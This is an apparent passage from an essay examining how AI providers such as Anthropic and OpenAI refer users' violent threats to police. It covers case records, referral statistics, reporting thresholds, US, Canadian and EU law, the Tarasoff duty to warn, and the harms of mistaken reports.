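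Anthropic reported threats against its staff or offices to San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026, according to police records described in Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the *San Francisco Standard*. Five of the threats came through Claude or customer support, and Anthropic gave the police identifying details in each case. *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (김, 2026) describes a later case in South Korea that involved the FBI.

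| What the user wrote | How Anthropic's staff saw it | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June: he would come to the office with his pistol | Credible, after a check found a violent criminal record | He said he had been angry about a refund, and he still uses Claude | Focal News |
| July: a bomb would reach the San Francisco office that afternoon | Not credible | Anthropic reported it the next day; any arrest is unconfirmed | Focal News |
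| August: he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive "in his sights" | The employee who spoke to police wasn't worried for his own safety | The user told the *Standard* he had been joking | Focal News |
| November: he would blow up the headquarters | Unknown | Korean police found no explosives and closed the case at his home | 김 |

Speed matters if a threat is real, but the July report came after the time when the user had said he would set off the bomb. Korean police reached the man's home eight days after his message, with a tactical unit waiting nearby. He told them he had been angry about one of Claude's answers and had sworn at it as a joke.

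Anthropic evidently reports some threats that its own staff doubt. Its privacy policy allows disclosure to prevent "serious harm to any person or to property", which is much broader than OpenAI's rule. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) criticizes the company for not publishing a threshold for reporting. According to The American Prospect, Anthropic also follows people over time through what it calls a "person-of-interest process". The company has good reasons to protect its employees, and a threatening message to its support desk resembles a threatening letter to any other business. But Anthropic has a strong incentive to report when it is both the target and the judge of a threat, and users might reasonably ask whether it would report an equally doubtful threat against a stranger.

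Police also need enough of the conversation to make their own judgment. In the August case, Anthropic gave them no transcripts, according to Common Dreams. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a similar complaint about OpenAI from the lawyer of a farmer in Brazil. Police accused the farmer of discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI's information reached Brazil through the FBI. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says that OpenAI supplied his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could show, for example, whether the messages were part of a story.

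### What referral counts leave out

On October 30, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. That is about two a day, or roughly one for every five or six million users. OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to news reports of two cases, the Brazilian one and a cyberstalking case in Florida. It didn't disclose how many referrals led to arrests, which countries received them or how many it had made in earlier quarters.

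Reports about child safety are far more common. OpenAI says it sent 126,597 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. The company may file several reports about one user or image and later supplement them, so this total is not a count of offenders.

Governments also ask OpenAI for data, and they made roughly two to three times as many requests of each kind in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months. OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of the 10 emergency requests in the earlier period. It may be applying a consistent standard when it refuses most emergency requests and makes hundreds of referrals on its own initiative, but the totals can't show this.

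The number of referrals a provider publishes doesn't show how well it chooses whom to report. Suppose two providers each make 200 referrals. The first provider's referrals include 100 people who are planning attacks, and it misses five others. The second provider's include only two, and it misses 50. Both publish the same count, although the second provider's threshold or its reviewers' judgment is clearly much worse. If either provider doubled its referrals, the new total wouldn't show whether it had found more attackers or disturbed more innocent people.

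The outcomes of past reports would help a provider decide when to report, though they are hard to interpret. If police visit someone and find no weapon, the person may have been harmless, or the visit may have stopped a plan at an early stage. An arrest doesn't prove there was a plot. A provider would need to ask the police what they found, how they responded and whether they considered the report useful, then follow the cases for a year or more.

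OpenAI would also need to study the people it decided not to report. An independent researcher with legal permission could check whether users whom OpenAI banned for violence but did not report were later charged with violent crimes. Cases just below the reporting threshold would be the most informative, because OpenAI would report them if it lowered the threshold slightly. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, with data on how well its safeguards work, but Rijo reports that it has not committed to publishing outcomes or error rates.

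### Imminence, credibility and severity

Three questions matter when a provider decides on a referral. Imminence is how soon the harm could happen. Credibility is how strongly the evidence suggests that the user intends the harm and could carry it out. Severity is how many people could die or suffer serious injury. The three can point in different directions, as these invented cases show:

- A man abroad is angry about a refund. He writes that he will bomb the provider's office this afternoon. Nothing else suggests that he has explosives or has traveled.
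- A teenager spends two months asking about past school shootings. He describes the layout of his school and says he knows where his uncle keeps the key to a gun cabinet. He mentions no date.
- A man writes that he is sitting outside his former girlfriend's house with a baseball bat, and that her new boyfriend gets home at eight.

| Case | Imminent? | Credible? | Could many people die? | Refer if imminent and credible? | Refer if credible and many could die? |
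|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Yes, if true | No | Yes, if true | No | No |
| School | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Baseball bat | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Neither rule is satisfactory by itself. Under the first, a provider wouldn't report the teenager until he named a day, and by then he may have stopped using the chatbot. The man with the bat wouldn't be reported under the second, although an immediate call to the police would probably do more good there than in any other case. A provider could refer any case that meets either rule, which would cover both of them without requiring a report about the refund.

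A simple calculation shows why the threshold should depend on severity. Let *p* be the chance that a user will attack, *e* the chance that a referral prevents the attack, *H* the harm of the attack and *C* the average harm of a mistaken referral. A referral does more good than harm if

$$p\,e\,H > (1-p)\,C$$

For the 500 debated cases in the earlier example, *p* was 4 in 500 and *e* was one in four, so the attack would have to be about 500 times as harmful as a mistaken referral. A school shooting easily meets that threshold, unlike a punch in the face.

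This reasoning can justify reporting far too many users. A mass killing may well be more than 8,000 times as bad as an unwanted police visit, and by this calculation that would justify reporting all 10,000 banned users. But the calculation treats *p* and *e* as fixed, and reporting so many people would probably change them. If users learned that any violent remark could bring the police, fewer dangerous people would reveal their plans. Officers who received thousands of weak reports would also spend less time on each and might miss the one about the teenager.

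Imminence matters mainly because it determines how much time the provider has. The provider has to act immediately on the man with the bat, but with the teenager it has time to ask a second reviewer, consult an expert in threat assessment and see what he writes next. If it bans him first, it can no longer see what he writes, and he is just as dangerous. A provider that finds a credible plan for serious violence should therefore decide whether to refer the user to the authorities before banning them, or at least on the same day.

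OpenAI has moved in this direction by not requiring a stated target or date, and mental health and behavioral experts help it with difficult cases, according to its April statement. It still describes its threshold as an imminent and credible risk, so outsiders can't tell what period "imminent" may now cover. OpenAI is also adding milder measures. ChatGPT will be able to end chats with users who seem fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause accounts after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

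Daniel's case meets neither rule. Even with his later question about the alarm's battery, nothing suggests that he wants to hurt anyone. A possible burglary is a reason to look more closely, but sending the police to his home would be a serious mistake if he is only looking for a witness.

### What the law allows and requires

In the United States, providers may report a planned attack but generally don't have to. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts the disclosure of users' messages, but a provider may give their contents to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. This exception fits the case of the man with the bat much better than that of the teenager.

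Courts have not clearly settled how the act applies to chatbots, since Congress wrote it for services that carry or store people's communications. A provider might also rely on the user's consent through its privacy policy, or argue that it was the intended recipient of the message. Because of this uncertainty, a cautious legal department has reason to prefer an "imminent" threshold.

By contrast, providers must report child sexual abuse material, and since 2024 the largest have faced fines of up to $850,000 the first time they knowingly fail to do so. This legal duty and the large fines encourage companies to report when in doubt, which helps explain why these reports outnumber OpenAI's referrals for violence by hundreds to one.

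Canadian privacy law also allowed OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar. Organizations may disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, though they must tell the person the information is about in writing without delay. They may also disclose it to the police on their own initiative if they have reasonable grounds to believe that someone is about to break the law. Neither provision requires disclosure.

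European law is stricter. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly if it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. The threat doesn't have to be imminent, so the article would probably cover the teenager.

It is unclear whether Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which applies to hosting services, covers ChatGPT. The act defines hosting as storing information that users provide, at their request. ChatGPT looks like a hosting service because it saves users' messages so they can reopen them. But users mainly ask it to generate answers, and the storage may be only incidental. OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the act, so it evidently accepts that the act covers some of its services, though not necessarily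 that Article 18 covers private chats. If it does, a rule of reporting only imminent threats would be too narrow in the EU.

Two California laws that took effect in January 2026 address related problems. SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report certain critical safety incidents to the state. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The incidents it lists include theft of a model and loss of control over one, so a user's threat to shoot someone wouldn't normally qualify. SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The procedure must include directing them to crisis services, but the law doesn't require operators to call the police.

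### The therapist's duty to protect

Therapists have faced a similar decision for half a century. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist could work out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff and alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

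Her parents sued. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. Warning the victim might be enough, or the therapist might have to call the police or take some other step. Many other states adopted a version of this duty, while some permit therapists to break confidentiality but don't require it. California later limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient makes a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

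The psychologist had reported the danger to the police, as critics say OpenAI should have done in June 2025, but Tarasoff was still killed. A referral protects people only if the police recognize the danger and can do something useful about it. If the target is known, someone also has to warn that person, which is difficult for a provider that has removed the target's name from its logs.

In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared homicide rates across states as they adopted different rules on therapists' duty to warn, and found that a mandatory duty was associated with about 5% more homicides. Patients may hide violent thoughts if they expect a report, or therapists may avoid patients who have them. The size of the effect is hard to believe, though, because a common estimate attributes only about 4% of violence in the United States to serious mental illness. Some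 other difference between the states may explain part of it. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that a duty to report saves lives.

Therapists also often misjudge who is dangerous. In *The Accuracy of Predictions of Violence to Others*, Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner (1993) followed patients from a psychiatric emergency department for six months. Of the patients clinicians had considered potentially violent, 53% committed violence, compared with 36% of similar patients who had not raised concern. The clinicians did better than chance, but they had met the patients in person, and violence was common in both groups. An AI provider's reviewer has only text from a stranger, and almost no users are dangerous.

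Chatbot providers also have fewer ways to help than therapists do, which makes it more tempting to hand the problem to the police. A therapist can see the patient again next week, change the treatment or arrange a hospital stay, while a provider can change how its model answers, suggest a crisis line or cut the user off.

### When reporting helps and when it harms

The best argument for more reporting is that attackers often reveal their plans. Peterson, Erickson, Knapp and Densley (2021) examined 170 people who carried out mass public shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019 and found that almost half had told someone beforehand. In most of the 67 foiled school attack plots that the US Secret Service studied, someone had noticed what the plotter was saying or writing and reported it. If some people now tell a chatbot what they would once have told a friend, the provider may be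 the only one able to report the plan.

These studies start from people who carried out or planned attacks and leave out people who said similar things without meaning them, so they can't show how many false reports a provider would make. A reviewer also usually can't ask what somebody meant or notice that they are joking, as a friend can.

A mistake can seriously harm an innocent user. In 2022, the journalist Kashmir Hill described in the *New York Times* how Google had wrongly reported a father, identified only as Mark, the year before. His toddler had a painful swelling in the groin, and a nurse asked for photos before a video appointment with a doctor. Mark took them on his phone, which automatically copied them to Google's servers. Google's software flagged the photos as child abuse, and the company reported him and disabled his account. He lost his email, family photos and phone number.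 San Francisco police obtained warrants for his Google data, including his searches and location history, before an investigator concluded that no crime had occurred.

Google refused to restore the man's account, including his email, despite police files that would have cleared him in court. The company said its reviewers had not seen a rash in the photos, and it had also found a video of his child in bed with his wife, unclothed. Human review didn't prevent the mistake, and each further search exposed more of the family's private life.

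A mistaken report of violence can be more immediately dangerous, because armed officers may arrive expecting an attacker. About one in five people whom US police have shot dead since 2015 showed signs of mental illness, according to the *Washington Post*'s database. Most visits end peacefully, as the one in South Korea did, but users who frighten a reviewer are more likely than average to be in a crisis when the police arrive. The officers may know only what the provider has told them.

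More reporting could also discourage people from seeking help. Somebody who has frightening thoughts about hurting a relative may tell a chatbot about them because they don't want to act on them. Views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by nearly 30% after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government in 2013, according to a 2016 study by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney. Confiding in a chatbot is different from reading an encyclopedia, and nobody appears to have measured whether referrals have changed what users tell ChatGPT or Claude. In August 2025, OpenAI said that it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. These cases can overlap with threats to others, since some people who plan to kill others also plan to die.

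A relative or a local mental health team may be more useful than the police when a user is in crisis but has no clear plan to hurt anyone. In April, OpenAI announced a feature that lets adult users name a trusted contact, whom the company can notify when the user may need support. This won't help if the user names nobody or if the contact is the intended victim. Some cities send mental health workers to emergencies without the police, but a provider with users in nearly every country would need to know which places offer this and which teams are available at night.

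If a provider calls the police, it can reduce the harm of a mistake by sending the relevant messages with the model's replies and telling officers how confident its reviewers are. Anthropic's staff expressed doubts in some of the San Francisco cases. The provider should also ask for the outcome. If the police clear the user, the provider can remove the flag, restore the account and use the case to correct its threshold. Mark had a police report that cleared him, but no one at Google was willing to act on it.
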